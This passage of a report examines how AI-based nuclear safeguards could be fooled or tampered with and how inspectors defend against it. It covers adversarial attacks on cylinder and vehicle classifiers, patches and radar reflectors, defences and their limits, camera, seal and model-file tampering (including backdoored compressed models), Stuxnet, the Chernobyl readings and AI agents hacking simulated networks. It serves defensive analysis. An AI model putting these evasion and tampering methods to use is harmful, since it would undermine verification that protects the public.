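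The next experiments used pictures of the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Cylinders 30 inches across carry uranium enriched to at most 5%, and the 48-inch types hold natural or depleted uranium. Real pictures of the cylinders are scarce, and the IAEA keeps its own confidential, so Sandia built a public set called Limbo. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall describe how they made it in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*. Software places three-dimensional models of the cylinders in photographed surroundings or an artificial oil refinery, varies the light, rust and camera position, and renders the image. Limbo contains one million of these images, plus hundreds of real ones for testing.

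Farley and Katinas ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on a subset of Limbo in *Deep Deception* (2023), a follow-up to a longer Sandia report. A model that had been highly accurate misclassified every attacked image, and the human eye could not detect the changes. Attacks on images with more than one target object also succeeded, which matters for safeguards because cylinders usually stand in rows, next to other equipment.

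The abstract reports a success rate of 100% but not the number of images. If the attack succeeded on 30 images out of 30, the true rate could still be as low as about 90%, or about 99% if it succeeded on 300 out of 300. The exact figure matters little, because an attacker who has the model and can edit every pixel nearly always succeeds against an undefended network. The experiment confirms that this holds for uranium cylinders, as expected, but it doesn't measure how hard the attack would be for someone without the model or the files.

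The accuracy of the attacked model also needs some context. Gastelum and colleagues trained classifiers on Limbo's artificial images and tested them on other artificial images of the 48-inch cylinders. More than 87% of the pictures that the models flagged did contain a cylinder (precision), and the models found more than 85% of the cylinder pictures (recall). Real photographs of the 30-inch type went much worse:

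| Pictures without cylinders used in training | Precision on real photographs | Recall on real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty backgrounds | about 0.28 | about 0.5 |
| Gas bottles, kegs and similar objects | about 0.58 | about 0.35 |

With similar objects in the training data, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of the real cylinder pictures, even with no attacker involved. These classifiers were used to improve the images and had not been tuned for best performance. Models that also locate each object had much better recall. Still, a state facing a classifier that misses this many cylinders would have little need for an evasion attack.

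The gap between artificial and real pictures may also explain why the attacks work. People recognise a cylinder equally well in both, even when they can tell which is artificial. The models do not, so Gastelum and colleagues infer that the models rely on features that people ignore. They admit that this interpretation may be controversial. If it is right, an attacker can change those features without anyone noticing.

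Sandia has since released Limbo's *Adversarial Images*, a download that contains a trained model, its training and test data, and altered pictures that the model gets wrong. Laboratories can use it to compare defences on the same material, but a fixed set of attacks doesn't test how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Changing the file or the scene

A state must gain access to the image file to edit a picture after the camera has taken it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) point out that an intruder with that much access to a network can do worse things than alter pixels. If the camera digitally signs each image when it is taken, changing even one pixel invalidates the signature. The attack that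 Sandia demonstrated is therefore mostly a threat to the inspectors' own cameras and foreign satellites if some other protection has already failed.

Safeguards researchers are working on software that searches the web for images of nuclear equipment. A company owned by the inspected state could alter every photograph on its own website so that this software misses the cylinders in the background. The company would not have to break into anything, and a signature would not help, because the company is the genuine source of the altered files. This attack is inferred from how such alterations work, and there is no known case of it.

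The company would not have the inspectors' model, so it would have to train a substitute, compute the changes on that, and hope that they transfer to the real one. Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses this way. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten everyday classes, and attacked it with the single-step method, giving the attacker less information each time:

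| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack (73% without) |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

When Zhang and colleagues also blurred the attacker's training pictures, to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Secrecy therefore helped the defender very little. This matters for the dilemma of disclosure, in which inspectors hesitate to show a model to the state it will be used to judge. If results like these held for safeguards models, keeping the weights secret would protect inspectors less than the dilemma implies, and they could disclose more at little extra risk. But the experiment used a simple network and tiny pictures, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the numbers will differ from model to model.

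### Patches, radar reflectors and decoys

A state that cannot edit the image file has to change what is in front of the camera. Researchers have done this in controlled settings. In one well-known example, the surface pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made a vision model classify it as a rifle. Attacks on models that locate objects usually use a patch, a printed or painted pattern that the attacker computes in advance and places on or near the object.

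Zhang and colleagues tested patches outdoors by flying a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) to film a Jeep driving through desert and dense foliage. They used three detection models, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of all three. When they added the patches to the pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero in every model. Printed patches worked only below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve their patterns from higher up.

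Even the successful attacks only partly worked. In the examples from 100 feet, the patches led the models to mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one. This error would not help a state that has to make 30 launchers look like 24.

Zhang and colleagues estimate from the geometry that a patch meant for a distant sensor would have to be at least the size of a football field. They conclude that this rules out vehicles and leaves only fixed or nearly fixed targets. Such a patch would be more feasible for a state hiding an enrichment hall than on a battlefield, because the state has a large roof and years to paint it. The estimate is extrapolated from a drone and was not tested on satellite images. In an image with 30-centimetre resolution, a vehicle 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers only about 670 pixels, which limits both the detail an attacker can paint and the information the detector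 can use.

The study's other reassuring result applies only partly to satellites. Even if a patch fooled the model in 99% of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. A satellite that takes one picture a day gives the detector far fewer chances. If each day were independent, the chance of at least one detection would take 69 days to reach 50%. But the days are not independent, because a pattern that works in one noon picture will probably work in the next. Satellite monitoring is therefore more vulnerable to a good patch than drone video is, although a violation that lasts for years gives the detector many chances to catch it.

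Radar satellites need a different trick, because paint barely affects them. A corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles, sends the radar pulse straight back and shows up as a bright spot. One that is a foot wide can outshine the objects around it. Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on military vehicles in public US Air Force radar images. They scored their model by mean average precision, which rewards it for finding vehicles, naming the type correctly and drawing the box in the right place:

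| Condition | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors scattered at random | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining on pictures with reflectors | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues think small reflectors are a poor way to hide something, because retraining the classifier undid almost all of the damage and a bright spot draws attention anyway. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could cover a scene completely.

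The score without reflectors also matters. Other researchers have reported accuracy above 99% on the same vehicles, but with each vehicle already cut out and centred. Finding the vehicle in a wider scene is much harder. Morić and Korda propose using software to count bombers at an air base. Anyone who relies on it should ask which of these two tasks a quoted accuracy refers to.

Silo covers and inflatable dummies work regardless of the model. They fool analysts as well as software, and the host can check the result by eye. Zhang and colleagues find that such ordinary techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than computed ones. But they are easy to prohibit. The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 already banned deliberate concealment that impedes verification, so a tarpaulin in the wrong place can itself count as a violation, while a painted roof is easier to explain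 away. A decoy also has to resemble the real object on every sensor that observes it, and an inflatable missile has neither the heat nor the radar reflection of a real one.

A computed pattern still has one advantage for a state that counts on automatic screening, which is that it can look strange as long as it keeps the picture out of the analyst's queue. This advantage shrinks if analysts also look at a random sample of the pictures that the software rejected. If they check 5% of the rejected pictures, and the altered object appears in 50 of them, they have about a 92% chance of opening at least one that shows it.

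In 2022, attacks of this kind were still rare outside laboratories, but Wendt expected them to become common soon. Communications of the ACM quotes Bruce Draper, who managed a programme on such attacks for DARPA, the US military's research agency, as saying that nothing had yet happened that gave him nightmares.

### Training models to resist

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns. For each training picture, the developers look for the change, within some limit ε, that does the most damage, and then train the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, they choose the weights θ that minimise the average over all pictures x, with correct labels y, of

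max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

where the loss measures how wrong the model is. To find the damaging change, developers commonly use projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the limit, takes many small steps along the gradient, and returns to the limit whenever a step goes past it. A textbook from eCampusOntario calls this the gold standard for testing robustness, because a model that withstands it will withstand most other attacks that use the gradient.

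The method only partly works. On CIFAR-10, the best models published by 2024 still misclassified about one attacked picture in four when the attacker could shift each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. An undefended network misclassifies nearly all of them. The improved result would still be poor for a verification system, because a state could prepare several versions of a picture and use the one that worked on its own copy of a similar model.

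The protection also covers only the kinds of change the developers anticipated. Retraining on reflectors restored the radar model's score because the defender knew what the attacker was using. If a host switches to netting or arranges the reflectors differently, the defender has to start again. Inspectors can wait, which soldiers usually cannot do. They can keep old pictures and run them through each new model, so an alteration made this year also has to fool later models.

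Zhang and colleagues tested two other defences on their CIFAR-10 network. The first was to split the training data among several models and keep spares in case someone stole the weights of the one in use. With three models, each had too little training data, and accuracy under attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. The second was to scramble the pixels by a secret rule before the model received them. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

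A defence that seems more promising against patches uses their dependence on scale. The defender enlarges and shrinks each picture, then compares the results from models trained for different sizes. A patch that works at one size is very unlikely to work at all of them, so disagreement between the models is a reason for a person to inspect the picture. Photographs can be combined with radar for the same reason, since paint that misleads one sensor does not affect the other.

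### Detecting altered pictures

Inspectors can try to detect altered pictures instead of making the model resist them. Farley and Katinas demonstrated this with a fast Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into waves of different lengths. Large, smooth areas such as sky consist mostly of long waves, and fine detail consists of short ones. A computed alteration typically adds fine, irregular grain across the whole picture. People don't notice the grain, but after the transform it can appear as an unusual amount of short-wave content.

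The weakness of such detectors is easy to see in the mathematics. If h is the detector's suspicion score, an attacker who knows about the detector can simply minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ) + λ · h(x + δ)

with λ setting how much weight to give to avoiding suspicion. The search then looks for a change that flips the label and also looks normal to the detector. Against the Fourier test, the attacker could restrict the alteration to longer waves. This usually makes the change larger, so the detector does raise the price of the attack. Farley and Katinas report that their test can detect attacks, which is a weaker result than holding up against an attacker who has planned for the test.

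The record of detectors against informed attackers is poor. Wendt found that new attacks had quickly overcome most of the defences proposed until then, citing among other work a paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Measuring a model's uncertainty, on the theory that altered pictures raise it, has worked no better. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, attackers who also push the uncertainty down can easily bypass the check. The same paper examines attacks that aim only to manipulate the uncertainty, whether or not the classification is correct. A state could use these to make harmless pictures look doubtful and overwhelm the reviewers with them.

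Inspectors can still use a detector, preferably one whose details they keep secret, since it catches careless attackers and costs little to run. But they can't treat a picture as authentic just because the detector didn't flag it.

### What a guarantee covers

Random smoothing offers something that the other defences lack, a mathematical proof that no small alteration can change the verdict, whatever method the attacker uses. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies and takes the most common verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class wins a share p₁ of the copies and the runner-up a share p₂, the verdict cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

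R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. In an example where σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the classifier labels 90% of the copies "launcher" and 10% "truck". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Adding noise blurs the difference between the original and the altered picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an alteration of size d shifts the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations, which limits how many classifications it can change. With σ = 0.5, an alteration of size 0.64 shifts them by 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the share of copies classified as "launcher" from 90% to 50% and raises the share classified as "truck" from 10% to 50%. Any smaller alteration leaves "launcher" ahead. The system estimates these shares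 from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability, which the operator chooses, rather than with certainty.

A radius of 0.64 is small. The size of an alteration is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, so turning a single pixel from black to white is an alteration of size 1, which falls outside the guarantee. An alteration of size 0.64 spread evenly over a picture of 720 by 720 pixels changes each pixel by less than a quarter of one brightness level. More noise can extend the radius, but noise of 0.5 is already heavy and may hide a launcher that covers a few hundred pixels.

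Suppose the host throws a tarpaulin over the launcher. If this changes a block of 100 by 100 pixels by 0.3 each, the alteration has size 30, about 47 times the radius. No realistic increase in the radius would cover a change that large. Even a perfectly robust classifier would not solve the problem, because the picture shows a tarpaulin and a model that reports one is correct. To learn what is underneath, inspectors need other evidence, such as a radar image or a record of the vehicle's arrival, or the right to have the cover removed.

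## Hacking of cameras, seals, data links and analysis software

The record of a vehicle's arrival usually comes from a camera that the inspected state hosts, so a state that can't fool the classifier could tamper with the record instead. In a Sandia review, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) write that ordinary hacking is often more practical than computing altered inputs if the attacker can get into the computers around the AI.

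### One picture from lens to verdict

Suppose an IAEA camera watches a hall of spent-fuel casks, and one night the operator lifts a cask out with a crane. The picture of the moving crane goes through several stages before an inspector judges it, and an intruder could interfere at any of them:

| Stage | What an intruder could do | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens | Put a photograph of the quiet hall in front of it | A second camera, or lights that change unpredictably |
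| Housing | Open it and feed other pictures to the electronics | A case that reveals any opening, and secure start-up |
| Storage | Delete or replace the picture on the memory card | Signature, running number, second copy |
| Transmission | Read, block or replace the picture on the way | Encryption, signature, running number |
| Server | Delete the file, or steal keys and passwords | Offline copies, few users, keys kept in separate hardware |
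| Model | Install a model that ignores cranes | Signed model file, test pictures with known answers |
| Analyst's screen | Suppress the alert, or display an older picture | Signed software, spot checks on a separate computer |

Much of this equipment runs unattended. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) counts over 1,400 IAEA cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. The cameras take still pictures at intervals of between one second and ten minutes or more. Long intervals are enough for a storage hall, because a crane needs time to move a cask, but they also leave an intruder fewer pictures of the violation to remove. If the lift takes an hour and the camera takes a picture every ten minutes, only about six pictures show it.

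### Digital signatures and keys

Data authentication has to establish that a picture came from the expected camera, that the camera took it at the expected time, and that nobody has changed it since. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 Sandia paper by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, explains that safeguards cameras do this by signing each picture inside the sealed housing, close to the image sensor, before sending it.

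To sign a picture, the camera first computes a hash of the picture and its time stamp. This hash is the same kind of fingerprint that two sides can record for a model file. The camera then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that stays in the camera, to produce the signature. Inspectors check the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may know.

In RSA, a common signature scheme, both keys are exponents. In a toy version, the private key is 7, the public key is 3 and the modulus is 33. If a picture's hash is 4, the camera calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The inspector calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone has painted the crane out of the picture, its hash will be a different number, perhaps 5, and the check fails. To sign the altered picture, the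 intruder would need the private key. Anyone can work out the 7 from the 3 and the 33, but a real modulus has hundreds of digits, and there is no known practical way to work out the private key from it on today's computers.

Some systems use one shared key for both signing and checking pictures. This is simpler, but an intruder who steals the key from the inspectors' server, or a technician who copies it while loading it into the camera, can then forge pictures that pass every check. If the camera generates its own private key and never releases it, there is no second copy to steal. The inspected state can also have the matching public key, which lets it check the pictures but not forge them.

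A signature doesn't stop someone from deleting a picture, so the camera numbers its pictures and signs each number along with the image. If picture 4,117 follows picture 4,115, the inspector knows that one is missing. The state can still blame a power cut, but this is less believable because the IAEA's cameras have long-lasting batteries. Interference on a radio link is a more believable excuse, unless the camera has kept a copy of the missing picture. Encryption is needed separately, to stop anyone who intercepts the pictures from viewing them.

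### Housings, seals and secure start-up

An intruder who can open the camera and extract the private key can forge its signatures. The IAEA's current cameras therefore keep the image sensor, critical electronics and keys in a protected core, and have an active mechanism that detects tampering. In many devices of this kind, opening the case erases the keys. Some housings also have optical fibres inside the walls, so drilling a hole interrupts the light.

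Seals protect the casks and the equipment around the camera. Fournier describes four types:

- The metal cap seal has unique markings on its inner surfaces. Inspectors remove it, take it back to headquarters and compare the markings with the original record. The IAEA checks about 16,000 a year.
- The COBRA seal contains a fibre-optic cable with many cores. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, which creates a pattern of light that inspectors photograph and compare on site.
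- An electronic seal sends light pulses through a fibre loop and records the time and length of every opening.
- A laser scanner maps the weld that closes a container, and inspectors scan it again later to see if it is still the same weld.

A metal seal has no software to hack, but inspectors learn of an opening only when they come back for the seal. They can query an electronic seal remotely and so learn of an opening much sooner, but an intruder can attack its keys and program.

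Secure start-up checks a device's software for tampering before running it. When the device switches on, a small piece of code in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the next in the same way. An intruder who has altered the software can't produce a valid signature for it. However, an old version with a known flaw still has a genuine signature, so the device also has to refuse anything older than the version it last ran. Secure start-up also doesn't stop an intruder from exploiting an undiscovered flaw in the current version once the device is running.

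If the host has had access to the equipment, inspectors may also want to test how the equipment behaves. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) addresses tampering with equipment that measures nuclear weapons in arms control. In differential fuzz testing, testers feed many varied inputs to two systems that should behave identically, such as a trusted copy and the machine at the site, and look for differences in their outputs. A host that knows the method could program its tampering to take effect only under conditions that random inputs are unlikely to produce.

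### A genuine picture of a false scene

The camera signs whatever image reaches its sensor. If the operator puts a photograph of the quiet hall in front of the lens, the camera's pictures will carry valid signatures but won't show the crane. Baldwin and colleagues call this tampering "before the lens" and suggest placing several cameras so that each can see another. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) gives another reason to install at least two cameras at the places where cylinders enter and leave an enrichment process: one may fail or have its view blocked.

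Baldwin and colleagues also tried projecting light into the scene. The inspectors' equipment would shine small coloured spots into the hall in an unpredictable sequence, and software would check that each picture contained the right spots. They tested this in the laboratory with a safeguards camera, lamps of four wavelengths and a tool box as the scene. One blue spot was visible to the naked eye in a brightly lit room, and the software could detect much fainter spots. They had not yet automated the check or synchronised the lamps with the camera.

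If each of the four lamps is randomly on or off in every picture, there are 16 possible combinations. An old picture has a 1 in 16 chance of showing the right one, and a series of five old pictures has a chance of about one in a million. A photograph or a recording would therefore fail almost at once. The method makes the attack much more difficult, but an operator could still succeed by measuring the colours as they arrive and adding them to a fake scene within a fraction of a second.

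Radiation detectors provide another check, since the IAEA often analyses their readings together with the pictures. A photograph placed in front of the lens would not stop a detector from picking up neutrons from a moving cask, so the operator would have to defeat both systems at the same time.

A valid signature also gives no information about the software that analyses the picture. If the model overlooks a crane, no one will examine the picture, even though it is genuine.

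### Stuxnet and the intrusions at the IAEA

A replay attack has already worked inside a nuclear plant, though the plant's owner was the victim. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the valves, so the plant appeared to operators to be running normally. The worm could spread through removable drives to computers with no internet connection. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

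A cheating state could use the same trick on inspectors, especially if they rely on readings from the operator's own instruments. But Stuxnet also shows the value of a separate channel, because the worm falsified the plant's readings but had no effect on the IAEA's surveillance cameras at Natanz. The Washington Post reported in February 2011 that the cameras had recorded workers removing about a tenth of the 9,000 centrifuges there.

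The known intrusions at the IAEA itself are less dramatic. In May 2011, the Associated Press reported that the agency was looking into inspectors' suspicions that Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops the inspectors had left unattended during visits. In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than a hundred experts who had worked with the agency. The IAEA said the details came from an old server it had already shut down. In 2013, it disclosed malware on some computers at its headquarters and said its own network was unaffected.

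There is no public evidence that anyone altered safeguards data in any of these cases. But the cases suggest that a laptop in a hotel room or a forgotten office server is a much easier target than a camera in a tamper-indicating case, and stolen passwords or inspection plans could help a state prepare a later attack.

### The Chernobyl radiation readings

The closest thing to a known case of false readings from a nuclear monitoring network comes from Chernobyl, though whether the readings were false is still disputed. Russian troops seized the Ukrainian plant on 24 February 2022. That night and the next morning, radiation detectors in the surrounding exclusion zone reported sudden spikes. Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023), in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, found spikes at 39 of the 66 working detectors. The largest in relative terms was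 576 times the normal level.

Interfax-Ukraine's *Excess radiation in Chornobyl zone* (2022) reported that Ukraine's nuclear regulator attributed the radiation spikes to heavy military vehicles disturbing contaminated soil. Wood and colleagues tested this explanation with a model that exaggerated the effect. They assumed that the top 3 centimetres of soil within 50 metres of a detector rose into the air and stayed there for an hour. Even then, the reading would at most triple. They also ruled out a leak from the plant, because the spikes did not spread outwards with the wind and the detectors later returned to their usual levels.

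Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, argues that someone fabricated the readings. Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* (2023) reports his finding that groups of 7, 9 or 11 detectors often spiked at the same moment although they stood miles apart, while detectors closer to them showed no spike. He thinks the most likely method was malicious code on the server that collected the readings, since hacking dozens of detectors one by one would have been far more work. Santamarta's *Seeing Through The Invisible* (2023) adds that the same network reported no spikes in April 2020, when thick wildfire smoke covered part of the zone.

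Wood and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the detectors' wireless signals. They point out that the detector at Slavutych, which has a cable-connected backup, showed no spike. This fits both explanations, because a forger could have left Slavutych out. They also need to explain why disrupted reception would produce plausible but inflated numbers at many stations at once, when missing or garbled data seem more likely. They propose testing their explanation in experiments with simulated military activity, though Santamarta considers interference extremely unlikely.

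A later survey led by the Ukrainian regulator supports both of them on the main point. Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024), an article on Santamarta's own blog, reports that the survey team found no trace of new contamination where detector readings had spiked and called the soil theory "barely plausible". The team did not say what caused the spikes.

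The evidence that could settle the matter is probably gone. Ukrainian officials say that Russian soldiers took the server's hard drives. The detectors keep 12,800 readings in memory and then overwrite the oldest, so if they store one an hour, the readings from February 2022 would have lasted until about August 2023. Nobody is known to have retrieved them. Zero Day discusses possible motives on both sides, such as supporting Russian claims about a Ukrainian dirty bomb or, for Ukraine, alarming the West, but calls this speculation.

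The numbers very likely did not reflect real radiation, but the case for deliberate fabrication rests on patterns in the data, without any recovered malware or server log. If each detector had signed its readings before sending them, a valid signature on an inflated number would have pointed to the detector, and an invalid one to something between the detector and the published data. The IAEA relied on incomplete figures from Ukraine and publicly cited a peak of about 9 microsieverts per hour, when the network's website had already shown more than 90.

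### Model files, libraries and outside suppliers

A camera can run on one small program that its makers check line by line. An AI system also depends on a model file with millions of weights that nobody can read in that way, and on software libraries, update services and chips from many suppliers. Smith and Ingram describe attacks on nearly all of these:

- In early 2024, researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A common file format allowed the files to run hidden code as soon as someone loaded them. Researchers were still finding such files a year later.
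- In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The standard installation tool chose the fake, which then sent files and user details to the attackers.
- The developers of Keras, another library, added a safe mode for loading models. An attacker could get around it with a model file in an older format, because the library still accepted those.
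- Developers often compress a model to fit on a small device. Researchers have built models that behave well at full size and misbehave after compression.
- An attacker with physical access to a computer can copy a whole model by recording the unencrypted traffic to its graphics processor.

The last two matter if the IAEA puts AI inside the cameras. Inspectors would have to test the compressed version of the model, because a clean result for the original is weak evidence that the compressed version is safe. The host would also have the hardware in its own building, so it could try to steal the model and use white-box knowledge of it to plan evasion attacks. Running the model in Vienna avoids both problems but requires sending or carrying the pictures there.

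An intruder who reaches the model can make it miss cranes, slow it down or flood it with false positives. Smith and Ingram list the last two among the new goals of attackers. A flood of false alarms would appeal to a cheating state because it looks like a bad software update, and the IAEA's staff might respond by making the model less sensitive.

Developers can also sign the model file and each library, and the computer then refuses to load anything that doesn't match. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the cryptographic records already used for photographs and video to datasets, software and models, so that users can detect tampering. Smith and Ingram also recommend loading models only in safe modes, scanning them for hidden code and testing them on an isolated machine first. But a signature shows only that a file came from a given supplier. If someone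 has broken into the supplier's systems or poisoned the training data, the harmful file will still have a valid signature.

The inspectors' existing software also needs attention. GARS, the program they use to review surveillance pictures, has been in service for more than two decades and has become increasingly hard to maintain, according to *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, a paper by IAEA and European Commission staff on its replacement. Flaws in software that is hard to maintain tend to stay unfixed for longer. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) treats a check of the AI as an addition to a full security assessment of the system around it, covering how the model might fail, what data it might leak and how each weakness would affect the whole system.

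### Testing a model while it is in use

A model that passed every test before installation may have changed since. Schanfein and Rynes (2022) address this problem for the IAEA in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust*. They worry that an adversary could manipulate data transmitted remotely from AI systems, and that the agency could then no longer defend its conclusions. They propose a simple program that tests the algorithm's decision-making over time to check that it works properly and that its output is trustworthy. They intend it as a blueprint for designers and users.

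Inspectors could apply the idea by mixing test pictures with known answers into the normal stream. Suppose a sound model misses 2% of crane movements and an intruder has replaced it with one that misses 20%. The inspectors insert 50 pictures of moving cranes and investigate if the model misses four or more. They would catch the replacement about 99% of the time and investigate a sound model about 2% of the time.

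This test works only if the intruder can't tell the test pictures from the real ones. Otherwise the altered model could answer the tests correctly and ignore cranes the rest of the time. The inspectors would also have to keep the answers on another computer. Even then, the test would miss a model that fails only in one rare situation, such as when a particular cask moves, unless one of the 50 test pictures showed that situation.

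### Hacking by AI agents

AI also makes hacking easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to hack, from first reconnaissance to full control. Given the same amount of computing power, a model released in August 2024 completed fewer than two steps on average, while one released in February 2026 completed almost ten. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

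The simulated network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the agents. A state trying to falsify pictures in secret would face a much greater risk, because a failed attempt that inspectors noticed would itself be evidence of cheating. The results are still a serious warning for the ordinary office networks where analysts work and suppliers write software, because those networks, like the simulated one, have many connected machines, reused passwords and unpatched programs.

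A sealed camera runs few programs, has no users whose passwords an AI agent could steal, and may have no connection if inspectors collect the pictures in person. An agent also cannot open the camera's housing or replace a seal. The simulations tested different kinds of targets, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could break into a sealed camera.

The host state can supply people to carry out the physical part of an attack, and it may have years to prepare. If it obtains a similar camera or a copy of its software, it could have an AI agent search for flaws without the inspectors knowing, then exploit one during a single visit to the hall where the camera is installed. Manufacturers can run the same search first and fix the flaws they find, but a fix doesn't protect a camera in the field until someone installs the fix. Cameras without a network connection may have to wait for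 the next inspection.

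## False plant data fed to systems that look for diversion

Inspectors can use a camera to check that nobody lifted a cask out of a hall, but they depend on measurements and bookkeeping to track material that a plant handles as a liquid, a powder or a gas, such as plutonium dissolved in a tank. Many of the numbers come from the operator. A state that falsifies them can remove material while the books, and the output of any AI that analyses them, look normal.

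### The material balance

The bookkeeping is called material accountancy. For each area of a plant and each period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

If nothing is missing, the result should be zero, but measurement errors almost always make it positive or negative. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, distinguish two kinds of error. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so repeating the measurement reduces it. Systematic error, such as that from a slightly wrong calibration, stays the same for some time, so repeating the measurement does not remove it.

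Suppose the errors in all four terms combine to a standard error of 2 kg. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.65 standard errors, or 3.3 kg. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. If 8 kg is missing, the result will centre on 8 kg instead of zero. That is 4.7 kg, or 2.35 standard errors, above the threshold, so the inspectors catch the loss about 99% of the time.

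Errors usually grow with the amount of material. At a plant with a standard error of 8 kg, inspectors would have to set the alarm at about 13.2 kg and would catch the same loss only about 26% of the time. To reduce the error, they send samples to a laboratory for destructive analysis, which is precise but slow and expensive.

They can also calculate the balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period. This finds a loss sooner, since a theft in January might otherwise go unnoticed until the end of the year. But twelve independent balances a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Consecutive balances are also not quite independent. If the January closing stock is recorded as too high, the calculated loss will be too low for January and too high for February. Inspectors correct for this and then apply a trend test,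 which adds up small shortfalls over many periods and raises an alarm when the total is too large.

### Books that balance after a theft

All this arithmetic assumes that the figures are honest. In the following example, an operator secretly removes 8 kg and then declares a closing stock that hides it:

| | True amount | Declared amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 100 kg |
| Inputs | 50 kg | 50 kg |
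| Outputs | 40 kg | 40 kg |
| Closing stock | 102 kg | 110 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 kg |

The declared balance is perfect, and a more sensitive test would not help, because the calculation only checks whether the four figures agree with each other. The operator could get the same result by declaring 8 kg too much waste or 8 kg too little input.

The false closing stock becomes the next opening stock, so the operator has to keep 8 kg of nonexistent plutonium on the books or remove it gradually, for example by declaring inputs 1 kg too low for eight months. If inspectors measured the inputs themselves, they would find a shortfall of about 1 kg each month. Each shortfall would be well below the alarm threshold, but trend tests are designed to detect this kind of pattern.

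### Flows, temperatures and digital twins

A plant also has many instruments that don't measure nuclear material directly, such as flow meters, thermometers and tank gauges. Using them for safeguards is called process monitoring, and researchers have worked on it since at least the 1980s. *The Power of Priors* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) reports that these readings are often more precise than direct measurements of nuclear material, but that attempts to combine the two have had mixed results.

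Machine learning can combine a plant's readings. Researchers train a model on the plant's normal behaviour to predict each reading from the others, and an alarm goes off when the readings keep differing from the predictions. The model may be part of a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant and takes in its data almost in real time. *Nuclear Data for Digital Twins* (Tsvetkov, 2026) lists what a twin for safeguards would contain: physical models of the reactor and its fuel; streams of flow, temperature and radiation readings; accounts of the nuclear material; and an AI layer that looks for anomalies.

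Suppose the operator pumps 500 litres of plutonium solution from tank A to tank B, but diverts 10 litres through a hidden pipe. If tank B has a base of one square metre, its level rises by 49 cm instead of 50 cm. A twin that tracks the volume leaving tank A can detect the missing centimetre long before the monthly balance. If the operator makes up the volume with water, the level looks right but the solution is more dilute, which a gamma-ray detector may reveal.

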